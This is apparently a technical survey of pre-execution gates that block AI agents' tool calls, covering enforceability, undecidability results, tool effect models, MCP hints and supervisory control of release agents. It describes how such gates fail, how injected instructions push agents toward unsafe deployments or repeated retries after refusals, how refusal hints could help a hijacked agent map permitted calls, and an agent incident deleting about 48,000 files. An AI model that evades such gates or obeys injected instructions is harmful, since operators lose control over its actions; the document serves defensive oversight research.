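Adding a deadline does not make a required outcome enforceable, even though "Bob gets an email within five minutes" is a safety property. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) shows why by comparing two rules, each with a limit of three time units. One forbids logging in for three units after a failure, and a monitor can enforce it by blocking logins. The other requires a delivery within three units of each request. That rule is broken by a tick of the clock, which no monitor can prevent. The paper therefore separates the actions a monitor can prevent from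 those it can only observe. A rule is enforceable only if every violation is already beyond repair at some action the monitor could have prevented.

In the transfer example, a gate can likewise only observe the bank's fee, so no gate can enforce the 500-euro limit exactly. The derived precondition enforces a stricter rule by allowing for the highest possible fee, so it sometimes refuses a transfer that would have stayed within the limit.

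If the developer doesn't want to rely on the model to send the email, other software has to send it. For instance, a single tool could update the event and then email the attendees, much as an edit automaton inserts actions. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot insert an action if it cannot produce the necessary data, such as a password. Here, the calendar already holds the data needed for a notice with the new time and place. The email may still fail to go out if the mail server is down. The developer could instead have the gate refuse any update until the agent has notified the attendees. A gate can enforce that order, but if the update then fails, Bob has been told about a change that never happened.

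### Whether an access right can leak

A gate only has to decide on the next call, but a developer often wants to know in advance what a set of rules will permit. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied this question for access rights in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). Their model is a table with a row for each user or process and a column for each file or other object. Each cell lists the rights that user or process has over that object. A command changes the table if certain rights are present. For example, one command lets a file's owner give someone else the right to read it. A right leaks if some sequence of commands can put it in a cell that did not contain it before. Owners can always share their own files, so asking whether a right can leak is useful only after trusted users have been left out.

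Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every set of commands and every starting table. Their proof uses access rights to simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each user stands for one cell of the tape, and a right the user holds over itself stands for the symbol in that cell. Ownership links each cell to the next. Another right marks the machine's position and current state. The commands carry out the machine's moves, creating a new user whenever it needs more tape. The right that stands for the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can decide for every machine whether that will happen.

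This matters for a gate when other people can act after the agent. Suppose a user asks the agent to share a folder with Joe. If every later change to the folder's permissions also passes through the gate, the gate can allow the sharing now and refuse any later change that would let an outsider in. If Joe can reshare the folder without going through the gate, the gate can prevent a leak through him only by refusing the agent's call. In that case, the derived precondition for sharing is that no sequence of steps by Joe and others can give an outsider access. Harrison and colleagues proved that whether such a sequence exists is undecidable in general, so the third premise, that a program can compute the derived precondition, may fail even when the forbidden state is clear.

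The result doesn't rule out an answer for a particular system, and Harrison and colleagues write that it shouldn't discourage people who verify operating systems. They give an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change to the table, but call such systems unrealistic. Even creating a file and recording its owner takes two changes. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found and corrected an error in the 1976 proof about how hard this restricted case is.

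The question also becomes decidable if no command can create new users or objects, but it is then PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, though the time needed may grow exponentially. A company that fixes its list of accounts and folders can therefore get an answer in principle, but perhaps not quickly.

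### Whether a rule can ever fire

A simpler question is whether a given rule can ever block a call. For example, a rule against sending email after the user revokes access is useless if a typo prevents the revocation from ever being recorded. The agent would run normally and the developer might never notice, so an automatic check for such rules would be valuable.

Ray proved that no algorithm can decide whether a rule will ever refuse a call if the rule can be any written in a language with two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero. Two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program. Ray builds a rule that advances a simulated program by one step at each call and refuses a call only when the program is about to halt. Deciding whether this rule can ever refuse a call would therefore mean deciding whether an arbitrary program halts. A gate could still enforce the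 rule easily, since it only has to update two counters at each call.

Ray also describes a more limited language in which the check is always possible and the problem is in PSPACE. In this language, counters only go up, counters for different recipients don't affect each other, and each test compares one counter, or one counter plus the amount in the current call, with a fixed number. The language still covers spending caps, quotas, "log in before access" and "send nothing after access is revoked". A daily cap doesn't need a counter that resets, because the gate can start a new counter each day if it gets the date from a trusted clock.

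These limits make the check possible because they leave only finitely many cases. If a cap is 500 euros and amounts are whole euros, all totals above 500 have the same effect, so the checker can treat them as 501. That leaves 502 possible totals. The checker also needs to examine only one recipient, because if any recipient's cap can be exceeded, a sequence of payments to that recipient alone will exceed it.

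The designer of a policy language has to decide which features are worth losing this check for. If refunds replenish a budget, the policy needs a counter that can go down. The rule "Total refunds may not exceed total payments" compares two counters that only go up, but Ray notes that such comparisons can make a language as expressive as one with counters that go down. Some rules outside the limited language may still be easy to analyze, but the designer can no longer promise an answer for every rule a customer writes. The difficulty of deciding whether a rule is enforceable at all also depends on the language. Basin and colleagues showed that this problem is PSPACE-complete for rules that a finite-state machine can check, and undecidable for context-free rules, a larger class that can describe nested structures such as matching brackets.

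Keeping records differently sometimes avoids the problem. Under the payment rule given earlier, each approval can cover only one payment. For identical payments, a gate could enforce this by comparing the number of approvals with the number of payments, but Ray's limited language can't express that comparison. If each approval instead has its own number, tied to a payer, recipient and amount, the gate only has to mark that approval as used, which the language can express. The user can then also see which approval led to which payment.

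## Describing what tools do

To derive a condition on a tool call, a developer needs a description of what the call may do, called the effect model. The second premise is that the effect model includes everything the call may cause. Many tool descriptions exist, but most cover what a call needs to work rather than what it needs to be harmless.

### Working and doing no harm

A command to delete a folder works if the folder exists and the system lets the agent delete it. It is harmless if the agent is authorized to delete every file the command would remove. A command can work and still do harm. The September deletion of about 48,000 project files presumably met every condition for working, since the files disappeared. A command can also be harmless because it fails, for example when the folder doesn't exist.

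In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) built a program that checks the conditions a tool call needs in order to work. They first examined 4,398 recorded runs of a coding agent and found that 43.9 percent contained at least one call that could not work, usually because it relied on a missing file or Python module. StateMirror reads each proposed command or script, lists what it needs, and looks up each item without running anything. For the command `python reproduce.py`, it checks among other things that reproduce.py exists in the current folder. On 2,508 labeled actions, StateMirror caught 72.2 percent of the faulty calls, and 94.0 percent of the calls it flagged were faulty.

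When StateMirror can't work out what a call needs, or can't complete a check, it lets the call through. That suits its purpose because a failed call usually wastes little, and agents that recovered from one took a median of three steps. A gate against harm must block such calls by default, since otherwise it would allow any script too complicated for it to analyze. StateMirror would also allow `python reproduce.py` even if the script erased the user's home folder, as long as the script and everything it refers to exist.

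### Contracts in ToolGate

*ToolGate* checks each tool call before and after it runs. It keeps a table of trusted facts, called the symbolic state. Each entry has a name, a value and a type, such as a location whose value is the text "New York". Every tool t has a contract, written as a Hoare triple {P} t {Q}. Before a call, the software tests the precondition P against the table and rules out any tool whose precondition fails. After the call, it tests the postcondition Q against the result. If the result passes, the software adds it to the table. Otherwise, it discards the result.

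In one example, a user asks about the weather in New York. The first weather tool needs only a location, so it passes the precondition check. It returns the temperature and "sunny" but omits the humidity, which the postcondition requires. The software discards the answer and tries a second weather tool, which returns all three.

This procedure works well for weather reports, but with payment tools it could pay a bill twice. Suppose the first tool sends the money and returns a receipt with a missing field. The postcondition fails, the table shows no payment, and the software tries the next payment tool. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, describe a similar failure, in which a payment goes through but the acknowledgment never arrives, so the software pays again. They therefore record effects separately from what the software has observed, so "unknown"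 means only that the software doesn't know whether the payment happened.

ToolGate's checks help agents finish tasks, though the figures given here do not measure harm. On a benchmark of real tool servers, precondition checks rejected 17.6 percent of calls, often because the model had invented a value such as a file ID. Postcondition checks rejected another 11.8 percent, most often because the result was empty. With GPT-5.2, average task success was 57.0 percent with both checks, 52.5 percent without precondition checks and 46.2 percent without postcondition checks.

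ToolGate's definition of the weakest precondition also concerns success. For a tool t, a table S and a desired condition Φ, it is

wp(t, Φ)(S) = for some result r: P(S), r = Exec(t, S), Q(S, r) and Φ(Update(S, r)).

Here Exec(t, S) is the result of running the tool, and Update(S, r) is the table after the software adds that result. The bank's unknown fee already showed why excluding harm requires "every" in place of "some". But that change alone would not be enough here. If the formula covered every result that passes Q, it would still leave out the payment with the faulty receipt. And Φ describes the updated table, which can differ from the world. A condition that excludes harm has to look like this instead, where W is the state of the world before the call:

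safe(t, Φ)(W) = for every state W′ that t may produce from W: Φ(W′).

The possible states W′ include those in which the tool reports an error, returns nonsense or never answers.

### What an action leaves unchanged

One of ToolGate's examples is a tool that lists the files in a folder. After a successful call, the software adds the list to its table. No other entry can change, because the software controls the table. It does not control the disk, so someone has to establish separately that the tool changes nothing there.

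The difficulty of stating everything an action leaves unchanged is known as the frame problem. With 20 tools and 48,000 files, a complete list of statements such as "this tool does not touch that file" could have 960,000 entries. Planning software usually avoids this by listing only what each action changes and assuming that everything else stays the same. If a description omits an effect, the software therefore assumes that the effect does not happen.

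Omitting an effect from a tool's description matters much less for success than for harm. Suppose the calendar agent's update tool also sends attendees an automatic notice that includes the user's private note on the event. The agent can reschedule the meeting without knowing about the notice. But if the tool's description doesn't mention the notice, a gate meant to keep the note private will allow the update, and the tool will send the note to the attendees. To predict success, a developer needs to know only the effects that the task depends on, but excluding harm requires knowing every effect that could matter to any forbidden state.

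Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, made this assumption explicit when they designed a planner for software agents that had to avoid harm. They required each action's description to list every change the action makes, including indirect ones. For example, a description of moving one block off another must also state that the lower block now has nothing on it. They also assumed that the agent knows the whole initial state, that only the agent changes the world, and that each action has a fully predictable result.

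### Deleting paper.tex

In Weld and Etzioni's main example, a user asks the agent to bring disk use below 90 percent. The user has also given the agent a standing condition:

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

For every f, the agent must not cause f to be neither on a backup tape nor still in existence as a file. The planner checks the command `rm paper.tex`, which deletes a file. The command's listed effect is that isa(paper.tex, file) becomes false. The planner compares this effect with the condition and determines that the command violates the condition exactly when paper.tex is not on tape.

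Dijkstra's assignment rule gives the same answer. Deletion sets isa(paper.tex, file) to false, so

wp(rm paper.tex, written.to.tape(paper.tex) ∨ isa(paper.tex, file))
= written.to.tape(paper.tex) ∨ false
= written.to.tape(paper.tex).

Weld and Etzioni give the planner four ways to respond to such a threat:

- Disavow: ignore the effect if it was already true at the start. This fails because paper.tex exists.
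- Confront: if the effect occurs only in certain circumstances, prevent those circumstances. This fails because `rm` deletes the file unconditionally.
- Evade: make the rest of the condition true, here by copying paper.tex to tape first.
- Refuse: drop the command and look for another way to free space.

The planner must therefore archive the file or leave it alone. A gate that can only refuse calls cannot add the archiving step, but it can report which condition failed so that the agent can archive the file and retry. The wording of a refusal greatly affects what agents do next. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* tested this in cases where no retry was safe. Agents retried after 48.2 percent of blocks when the notice mentioned only that the data had a new version and included a possibly outdated copy, but after only 1.6 percent when it gave the failed condition and the current value.

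Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb condition forbids only new violations. If a file had already vanished without a backup, a gate that required every file to exist or have a backup would block all further calls. Under dont-disturb, the agent can keep working because it didn't cause that loss.

The calculation above also depends on the convention about unlisted effects, since it leaves written.to.tape unchanged only because the description of `rm` doesn't list an effect on the tape. Suppose a storage service keeps a disk's backups on the disk itself, and the description of its delete command doesn't list their loss as an effect. The gate would allow the deletion because a backup exists, and the deletion would destroy both the data and its backups. Weld and Etzioni's test is fast, taking time proportional to the number of listed effects times the size of the condition, but it can't detect unlisted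 effects.

### Shells and code interpreters

A shell tool accepts any command, and a code interpreter accepts any program. No fixed list of effects can usefully describe such a tool, so the gate has to work out the effects from the text the model writes. The rules for assignment and sequence are enough for a simple sequence of operations. The gate can handle a branch by checking both paths, but loops are harder to analyze.

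Suppose an agent submits a script that makes n transfers of 40 euros each, when the day's total is already s and the limit is 500:

i := 0; while i < n do (s := s + 40; i := i + 1)

If n is 2, the gate can write out both transfers and work back through them. If n comes from a file, there is no last transfer to start from. Hoare's rule for loops instead requires an invariant, a condition that is true before the loop and that every pass preserves. The obvious candidate, s ≤ 500, doesn't work: at a total of 480 it is true, but one more transfer brings the total to 520. This one does work, as long as i ≤ n:

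s + 40(n − i) ≤ 500

The left side is the money already spent plus the money the script has yet to spend. Each pass adds 40 to the first amount and takes 40 from the second, so their sum stays the same. Since the second amount is never negative, s never exceeds 500 during the loop. At the start i is 0, so the derived precondition is s + 40n ≤ 500. If the agent has already spent 420 euros, n can be at most 2.

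Someone had to think of that invariant. Software can find invariants for many loops, but no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it deletes paper.tex, as with the rule about saved scripts. A script could simulate another program and delete paper.tex when the simulation ends. A checker that was always right could therefore decide whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

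A practical checker can still avoid misses by over-approximation, which means assuming every effect it can't rule out. For example, if the command `rm -r "$DIR/cache"` gets DIR from a settings file the checker can't read, the checker has to assume that the command could delete a folder called "cache" anywhere. The gate therefore blocks the command, which is a false block if DIR was the test copy.

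Such gaps are common in real scripts. Of the 390 faulty calls that StateMirror missed, Shan and colleagues traced 201 to its failure to extract what a piece of code or a shell command needed. Following imports two levels deeper helped little, catching eight more faulty calls but adding 11 false alarms. A gate meant to prevent harm would have to refuse any script with this kind of gap, including many harmless ones.

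*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* measured how often coarse conditions block an agent unnecessarily in a simpler setting, a database that other programs change while the agent is planning. It tested three gates on 1,600 harmless changes each. The first refused whenever a system-wide counter had moved, and it blocked the agent every time. The second refused whenever the relevant record had changed, and it blocked the agent 80 percent of the time. The third checked the actual safety condition and never blocked the agent. All three prevented every unsafe write on the hazards that the conditions covered, so the coarse gates' extra refusals added no safety there.

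A developer who has to provide a shell can instead check each operation as the script attempts it, or use a sandbox to limit what the script can reach.

### Narrow tools

The developer can also replace the shell with narrow tools that each do one thing. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* uses sixteen, including one that restarts a failed job and one that deletes an unused artifact (a stored file). The contract for deleting an artifact requires that the artifact still exists, that nothing refers to it, that policy allows the deletion and that an integrity check passes. It lists the effect as the artifact being deleted. The contract is short enough that a single database command can check the conditions and make the change, so no other program can alter that record in between.

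The study tested five further hazards that these contracts did not mention, and the gate with the exact conditions let all five through in every trial. In one, another program started using an artifact just before the agent deleted it. The contract checked the reference count in the artifact's own record, but the new reference was in a separate table. The two coarse gates missed this hazard too, because the new reference changed neither the artifact's record nor the system-wide counter.

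Repairing that contract took two attempts. The first added a check of the reference table, which stopped the deletion if the new reference was already saved. But if another program was still saving the reference when the deletion began, the artifact was deleted anyway, in all 100 trials. The second attempt worked by making both programs take the same lock before touching the artifact, which required changing the other program as well as the agent's tool.

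Narrow tools also limit an agent to jobs that the developer anticipated, and the developer has to build and describe each one. They are probably still worth using for an agent that handles refunds or calendar changes. But a coding agent would be much less useful without a shell, since it has to run whatever programs a project contains.

### Hints from tool servers

Many developers connect their agents to tools that other people wrote, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites Stein, who analyzed 177,436 public tools and found that tools that directly modify external environments rose from 27 to 65 percent of tool usage between November 2024 and February 2026.

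A tool's server can attach hints about its behavior. A March blog post by the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) explains the four hints, each of which is either true or false:

| Hint | Meaning if true | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool modifies nothing | False |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | False |
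| openWorldHint | It interacts with outside entities | True |

When a tool has no hints, the assumed values are cautious, so even a weather lookup counts as potentially destructive. This is another over-approximation, and the maintainers acknowledge that client programs vary in how strictly they apply these values. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), makes hints optional and requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A dishonest server could mark a tool as read-only even though it deletes the user's files.

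Even an accurate hint lacks the detail needed to reason backward from a forbidden outcome. If a tool is marked as destructive, the client can ask the user for confirmation, but the hint doesn't identify which files a call would destroy, so a gate can't check them against a list of protected files. One of the specification's examples is execute_sql, a tool that runs any database query it receives. Its hints are the same whether a query reads a single row or deletes a whole table. A Model Context Protocol interest group is considering whether the protocol should support hints at run time.

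The read-only hint is also a poor guide to whether a tool leaks data. A tool that fetches a web page may modify nothing, but it sends the website's owner the page's address, including any secret the agent has put in it. The specification also lets a server choose arguments to be copied into the header of a web request, where proxies and other machines along the way can read them, though it advises against doing this with passwords and other sensitive data. A complete effect model of a tool whose arguments are copied this way has to include those machines as recipients.

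Trofimov and Novikov argue that a single scale from reversible to irreversible leaves out information that software needs about a tool. Deleting the same file twice has the same effect as deleting it once, but the order matters if another call writes to the file. Two calls that each add 1 to a counter can run in either order, but repeating one by mistake makes the count wrong.

The protocol's hints cannot fully express any of the capabilities they consider necessary to prevent failures like the double payment, such as reliably finding out whether the first payment went through. They also examined 98,291 tools from the protocol's official registry and found that servers widely set the hints. In a different sample of 1,856 tools, however, *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found hints of any kind on only 325.

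A developer could try to identify destructive tools automatically by using a program to analyze their code. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) compared one such program with human judgment on 40 randomly chosen code repositories. People identified 319 destructive tools, and the program flagged 54 of them. It found 134 more without flagging them and failed to find the remaining 131. Many of the tools it missed were hard to spot because the code created them indirectly, for example by generating them from a table.

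Written descriptions can also be wrong about what a tool's code does. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) advises developers to disclose any changes a tool makes and any data it sends elsewhere.

### Contracts inferred by language models

Language models can draft the missing contracts. In *Contract2Tool*, Babu and Iyer (2026) gave models the names, descriptions, input formats and documentation of 100 synthetic tools, along with records of the tools in use. For each tool, the models listed the facts a call requires and the facts it produces, and assigned a risk level. For example, a tool that updates a calendar event may require the event's identifier, produce an updated event and have a high risk level because it changes something outside the agent.

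Babu and Iyer then used the contracts to show an agent only the tools it needed for its next step. Agents completed 98.0 percent of tasks with contracts inferred by Claude Opus 4.8 and 99.0 percent with handwritten ones. This is good evidence that a model can infer what a tool needs to work. It is much weaker evidence that a model can infer what harm a tool could do, because a contract that omitted a dangerous side effect could still lead the agent to the right tool and count as a success.

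The records of use are the most promising source for side effects because they include the state before and after each call. Comparing the two states can reveal changes that the documentation doesn't mention, but only in the facts that someone chose to record. If a tool secretly sends a copy of each document to its maker and the record covers only the user's files, the two states will look the same. Babu and Iyer also relied mainly on successful runs, which would not show what a tool does when it fails halfway.

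Recorded runs can show that a tool causes a change, but however many runs lack that change, they don't prove the tool can't cause it. A gate can safely add effects inferred by a model to a tool's description, though it may then block some permissible calls. Removing an effect from the cautious default requires stronger evidence, such as a review of the tool's code or a restriction that makes the effect impossible.

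## Working back when the agent does not control what happens next

Even a complete effect model of a tool call may not be enough, because the harm can come from events after the call. Suppose an agent starts a software release. A few minutes later an incident leads the company to freeze all releases, but the rollout continues and the new version goes live during the freeze. Neither the freeze nor the completion of the rollout was a tool call, so a gate could have prevented the outcome only by blocking the call that started the release.

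The rule for bank transfers has the same gap. It keeps the day's total at or below 500 euros after each transfer. But suppose the bank will also pay a 30-euro standing order at some point that day. While that order is pending, any total above 470 euros is already too high. If two such orders are pending, the limit is 440 euros, and finding it takes a second round of working backward. The third premise requires these rounds to end in a condition that a program can compute and that still lets the agent finish its task.

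### Removing states until nothing changes

Control engineers worked on this problem in the 1980s, with factories and communication networks in mind. In *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987), Ramadge and Wonham studied systems that change through separate events. Their controller, called a supervisor, can block some of these events but not others, and it cannot force an event to happen. Their later survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), includes the example of a machine that is idle, working or down. A supervisor could prevent such a machine from starting but not from breaking down. Similarly, an agent's gate can block tool calls but not tool results, human decisions or outages.

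To find out which calls the gate must refuse, a program lists every state the system can reach and then works backward:

1. Remove the forbidden states.
2. Remove every remaining state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a removed state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it removes nothing more.
4. Have the gate refuse every tool call that leads to a removed state.

In symbols, let Q be the set of reachable states and B the set of forbidden ones. Then

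W₀ = Q without B

Wⱼ₊₁ = Wⱼ without the states from which some uncontrollable event leads outside Wⱼ.

If Q is finite, the procedure must stop, because every round except the last removes at least one state. The final set is a fixed point: another round would leave it unchanged. Wonham and Ramadge, in *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language* (1987), proved that the procedure yields the largest such set. If the system's starting state is in the final set, the gate keeps the system out of every forbidden state; otherwise, no gate can do so.

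A gate that refuses every call may also pass this test, so the method adds the condition that the task can still be finished. Ramadge and Wonham mark certain states as completed tasks and call a system nonblocking if it can always reach one. The program therefore removes any state that has no path to a completed task through the remaining states. An uncontrollable event in a remaining state may lead to a state that was just removed, so the program alternates between the two kinds of removal until neither changes anything.

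### The release agent

Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, apply this method to an agent that plans a software patch, runs tests and a security scan, asks a human for approval and deploys the patch. The forbidden outcome is a release that goes live during a freeze. Four states are enough to show the problem:

| State | What can happen next | Can the gate refuse it? |
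|---|---|---|
| Idle | The agent starts the rollout | Yes |
| Rollout started | An incident freezes releases, or the rollout completes normally | No |
| Started while frozen | The rollout completes, or the freeze ends | No |
| Live while frozen | This state is forbidden | |

The program first removes "live while frozen". It then removes "started while frozen", because the rollout can complete from there and the gate can't block its completion. Next it removes "rollout started", because an incident can happen at any time. "Idle" stays, because the only way from there to a removed state is a call the gate can block. The gate must therefore block any call that starts a rollout.

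That is safe, but the agent never releases anything. Gu and Zhu's full model of this system, which has 30 reachable states, leads to the same conclusion. In that model, the task also can't end if a human approves a release that the gate will never allow. The gate could avoid this only by blocking the human's decision, which it can't do. Once the model treats that decision and the test results as uncontrollable, no gate can both keep the system safe and ensure that the task can always finish.

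The problem is in the deployment tool, which leaves no call for the gate to block once a rollout has begun. Gu and Zhu therefore split the release into two phases, so that the rollout only prepares the new version and a separate call publishes it. If a freeze begins in between, the gate blocks publication until the freeze ends, or the agent discards the release. With this change, the program removes only the two forbidden states out of 32, and the agent can deploy. Other tools could use the same design, such as an email tool that places each message in an outbox and sends it only after a second call.

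The model should mark an event as refusable only if the gate can actually refuse it. Gu and Zhu also tested the one-phase release with its completion marked as refusable, and the computation then permitted deployment. A gate built from that model would let rollouts start on the false assumption that it could stop them later.

The two-phase design still leaves a short interval between the gate's check and publication. Gu and Zhu's guarantee assumes that no incident begins in that interval. This assumption is far easier to satisfy for one quick publishing step than for a whole rollout.

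### Why no safe gate allows more

The computed gate is the most permissive safe one. Any other gate that avoids the forbidden states and always leaves a way to finish lets the system reach some set of states. None of these states is forbidden, no uncontrollable event leads out of the set, and every state in it has a path to an end that stays inside it. No state in the set can therefore be the first one the program removes, so the program removes none of them. Every call that the other gate allows leads to a state in this set, so the computed gate allows it too.

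This is the counterpart of Dijkstra's weakest precondition for a system that also changes on its own. Like the weakest precondition, it depends on how the system is modeled. If the state recorded more facts, such as whether engineers were already investigating a fault, the gate might be able to allow more tool calls.

The computation happens in advance, so at run time the gate only looks up the current state in a table, but that table can be very large. In Gu and Zhu's analysis, the time for the removals grows at most in proportion to the square of the number of states multiplied by the number of possible actions. Ramadge and Wonham warn that the number of states can itself grow exponentially with the number of components. Ten independent tools with three states each have 59,049 combinations, and twenty have about 3.5 billion. The third premise is therefore realistic for a release process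 or a refund desk, but much less so for a general assistant, unless the developer can break the problem into smaller parts.

### Approvals that a call uses up

As with payments, one approval should cover only one release. Gu and Zhu handle this with a Petri net, a model in which places hold marks and actions add or remove them. A human's approval adds a mark and each deployment removes one, so

unused approvals = initial approvals + approvals given − deployments.

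Each deployment must remove a mark, so deployments can never outnumber approvals. A simple "approved" flag wouldn't ensure this, because it would stay on after each deployment. Each mark can also carry a digest, a short fingerprint of the approved version, so that the agent can't use the approval for a different version.

The developer decides for each condition whether a call uses it up or only tests it. In the release model, starting a rollout uses up the approval and the slot in the release schedule but only tests that no freeze is in force.

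The counting rule works for any number of approvals without a search through states, because only calls that the gate can refuse use up approvals. But an incident can start a freeze at any time, and the gate can't prevent it, so the release agent needs the backward computation. A counting rule also doesn't ensure that the agent can finish its task, because the agent may use up a budget halfway through.

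Gu and Zhu tested the approval rule on a scripted agent that sometimes obeyed an injected instruction to deploy immediately. They varied the probability of this from 0 to 50 percent and ran 10,000 episodes at each setting. The rule let through no unauthorized deployments. They compared it with a simulated filter that caught 70 or 90 percent of injected requests. Even without injections, about 15 percent of episodes with the filter ended in an unauthorized deployment, because the agent sometimes requested deployment too early and the filter checked only for attacks.

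The gate's perfect score follows from its design, because a deployment without an approval has no mark to remove. The test involved no incidents, so it didn't exercise the backward computation. It also used a script, so it didn't measure how a language model would respond to refusals. The gate doesn't check the patch, so the agent can deploy one with a hidden backdoor if a human approves it.

### The cost of a refusal

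In classical supervisory control, a refused event doesn't happen. But when a gate refuses an agent's tool call, the agent receives an error and may try again. Each attempt requires another call to the model, so the most permissive safe gate can lead to many extra calls.

In an example from Gu and Zhu, an agent can go straight to its goal or pass through a "room" in which it may propose an unsafe call. Entering the room is safe, so the most permissive gate allows it and then refuses the unsafe call however often the agent proposes it. A stricter gate keeps the agent out of the room. Let a be the probability that the agent proposes entering the room rather than going straight to the goal, and b the probability that, once inside, it proposes the unsafe call rather than leaving. The expected number of model calls is

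most permissive gate: 1 + a/(1 − b)

stricter gate: 1/(1 − a).

If a is 0.5 and b is 0.99, perhaps because the agent keeps trying to follow an injected instruction to make the unsafe call, the most permissive gate needs 51 calls on average and the stricter one needs 2. The most permissive gate's average grows without limit as b approaches 1. If a is 0.99 and b is 0.01, the stricter gate needs 100 calls on average and the most permissive one needs 2.

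Gu and Zhu show how to calculate, from an estimate of what the agent will propose, which extra refusals are worthwhile. A wrong estimate can waste model calls, but it can't make the gate unsafe, because the method only adds refusals to a gate that is already safe.

In the release model, the agent may run the tests and the security scan in either order. Suppose it often requests deployment prematurely when it has run the tests but not the scan. The gate can prevent these requests by requiring the scan first, but it must then refuse any attempt to run the tests before the scan. With the probabilities Gu and Zhu chose, this is worthwhile if the agent makes the premature request more than 43/60 of the time (about 72 percent). At 90 percent, premature requests add about 4.4 refusals per run under the most permissive gate, and requiring the scan first reduces this to about 1.2.

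These calculations assume that a refusal doesn't change what the agent is likely to propose next, but real agents may adapt, give up or get stuck. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) found in *MENTOR* that agents often repeated blocked calls when a gate gave them no guidance. MENTOR translates a written manual, such as a company's travel policy, into formal rules. It then treats the task as a game in which the agent chooses calls and the environment determines their results. A call is unsafe if it breaks a rule immediately or makes a later violation unavoidable. When MENTOR refuses a call, it quotes the rule and suggests a permitted call, such as checking the distance before booking a trip.

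MENTOR also prevents the agent from declaring its task finished while a required step is missing. This would help with the calendar agent that moves a meeting and then stops without telling Bob. The agent can still fail to send the email, though, because MENTOR stops enforcing this requirement after a preset number of calls.

In one set of airline tasks, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded in all five attempts on 34 percent of tasks without MENTOR and 61 percent with it. In a set of retail tasks, the figure for Claude Haiku 4.5 rose only from 23 to 26 percent, a difference within the margin of error. The gate also depends on language models to translate the manual correctly, which Anand and colleagues don't guarantee. Another model converts free-text tool results into the facts that the gate checks, and an error in that conversion can lead to a wrong decision.

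Gu and Zhu's cost calculation requires the gate to hide which calls it would allow. This also forces an attacker to discover those calls one refusal at a time. MENTOR's suggestions help an honest agent finish its task, but they also give a hijacked agent some of that information without it having to be refused first.

### From the model to the running system

The computation proves that a model of the system never reaches a forbidden state. Gu and Zhu show that the guarantee extends to the running system under four assumptions, and describe what can go wrong without each of them:

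| Assumption | Failure if it is false |
|---|---|
| The model's starting state matches the real system | The model starts with an approval that no human gave |
| Each call or event changes the model in the same way as the real system | The software mistakes a deletion of the production database for a deletion of a test database |
| Every unsafe condition of the real system corresponds to a forbidden state | The forbidden states don't include a credential leak |
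| Every consequential action passes the gate, and every outside event is reported to it | The agent calls the deployment service directly from a shell, or an incident freezes releases and nobody tells the gate |

Most of this repeats the five premises, but it adds an important duty to report outside events. A sandbox can stop the agent from reaching the deployment service directly, but it can't ensure that incident reports arrive. If the gate receives a report of an event that should be impossible in the current state, it stops allowing calls and alerts a human. An unreported incident triggers no alarm, and neither does a late report, because it looks like any other report. Gu and Zhu suggest that the gate could check with the source of freezes before it allows each release. They think the software that matches each proposed call to an action in the model is the part most prone to error in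 practice.

### Bounding the chance of harm

Supervisory control treats every possible event as though it will happen at the worst moment. It would forbid the one-phase release even if an incident interrupted only one rollout in a million. A developer who will accept a small risk needs a method that uses probabilities.

Baheri and Wei, in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe the agent's situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it has permission to write files. Each combination of answers is a state. Let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability that call a leads from state s to state s′. Let Vₖ(s) be the worst-case chance of harm within the next k calls, whatever the agent does within the gate's limits. V₀ is 1 for an unsafe state and 0 for any other. For states that are not yet unsafe,

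Vₖ(s) = the maximum, over permitted calls a, of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₖ₋₁(s′),

where the sum covers every possible next state s′. The value stays at 1 once harm has occurred and at 0 once a human has taken over.

Suppose each rollout has a 2 percent chance of going live during a freeze and otherwise returns the agent to idle. The worst-case risk is 0.02 for one call, 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0396 for two, and about 0.096 for five. If the developer accepts a risk of at most 5 percent over five calls, the gate can allow at most two rollouts, and it can enforce that limit only if the state records how many the agent has started.

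The method assumes that stopping the agent and handing control to a human is always safe. In the one-phase release, stopping the agent halfway through a rollout wouldn't prevent the release from going live. The example above avoids this problem by treating the whole rollout as the result of a single call.

In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, so Baheri and Wei estimate them from logs of past runs. For each combination of a state and a call, they choose a number of records n in advance and use exactly the first n results. They can't choose n after looking at the logs, because how often an agent made a call may depend on how earlier calls turned out. The estimated probabilities may differ from the true ones by up to

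β = √((2/n) · ln((2ᵐ − 2) · R/δ)),

where m is the number of possible results, R is the number of state–call pairs with uncertain results, and δ is the accepted chance that the estimate for any pair is off by more than β. The difference is the sum of the absolute errors over all results. The program then calculates the risk for the worst probabilities within this range, by shifting up to β/2 of the probability from the safest results to the most dangerous ones.

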